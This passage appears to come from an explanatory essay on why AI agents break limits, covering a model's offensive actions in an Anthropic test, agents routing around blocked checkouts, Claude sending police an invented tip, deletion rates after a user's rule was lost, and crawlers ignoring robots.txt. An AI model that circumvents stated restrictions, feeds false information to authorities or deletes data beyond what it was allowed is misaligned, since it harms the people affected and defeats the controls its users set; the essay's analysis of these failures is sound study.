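Doubt about whether it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain Claude Mythos 5's offensive actions. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation, it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

The experiment involved one transcript, and the model was following instructions to carry out an attack. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and in some of the incidents the models tried to stop the task. Severe cases also seem rare. A later search that began with about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious as these four, although most of those transcripts didn't involve internet access.

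The cases in the October review fit disregard better than simple misreading, because an agent that looks for a way around a restriction has usually noticed that it is blocked. It may still misunderstand why. A limit in a web tool can look like a technical fault, and people routinely work around faults. An agent might reasonably try again if the ink shop's checkout returns only "request failed", but trying another route is much harder to excuse if the message is "automated orders are not allowed". Clear refusals are therefore useful even when an agent can already tell that it is blocked.

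With the sensitive form, Claude sent a police department an invented tip, according to Rijo. This case is different because a tip form is open to the public, so there was probably no prohibition for Claude to misread. A manifest could have required a person to confirm the submission, but an agent shouldn't need a manifest to know that it mustn't give the police false information.

The evidence about agents in general is less direct. More reasoning hardly changed the rate of unauthorised actions that Zhang and colleagues observed. If hasty reading had caused most of these actions, the rate should have fallen, so the result is weak evidence that agents disregarded the limits. But a model could also reason at length from the same wrong assumption about what its user wanted. The test recorded what agents did and not whether they recognised the limit, so it can't show whether they misunderstood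 the limit or disregarded it.

If agents overstep at rate *u* when a limit is missing or unclear, and at rate *c* when it is clear, then clearer signals can prevent at most a fraction (*u* − *c*)/*u* of those failures that occur without a clear limit. In the earlier email experiment on lost instructions, *u* was 37% and *c* was 8%, so keeping the user's rule in the summary could have prevented up to about four-fifths of the deletions that happened after the rule was lost. This rough estimate is uncertain because only 25 sessions kept the rule and the groups may have differed in other ways.

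For many crawlers, the same fraction would be close to zero. "Disallow: /" is about as clear as a prohibition can be, but about three-quarters of the requests Kim and colleagues counted during the total ban were for forbidden pages. The developers of those crawlers either hadn't programmed them to check robots.txt or had programmed them to ignore it.

Marro and colleagues accept that a manifest can't by itself align the interests of site owners and visitors. They argue that the major problem on most of the web is ambiguity, not malice. The crawler results don't fit that view well, but Marro and colleagues designed their format for agents willing to comply. Such an agent might buy from the ink shop without confirmation because the manifest was unclear, and a corrected manifest would prevent that. An agent that sees the confirmation requirement and treats it as an obstacle to finishing the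 order will stop only if the shop's server or the operator's software blocks the payment.
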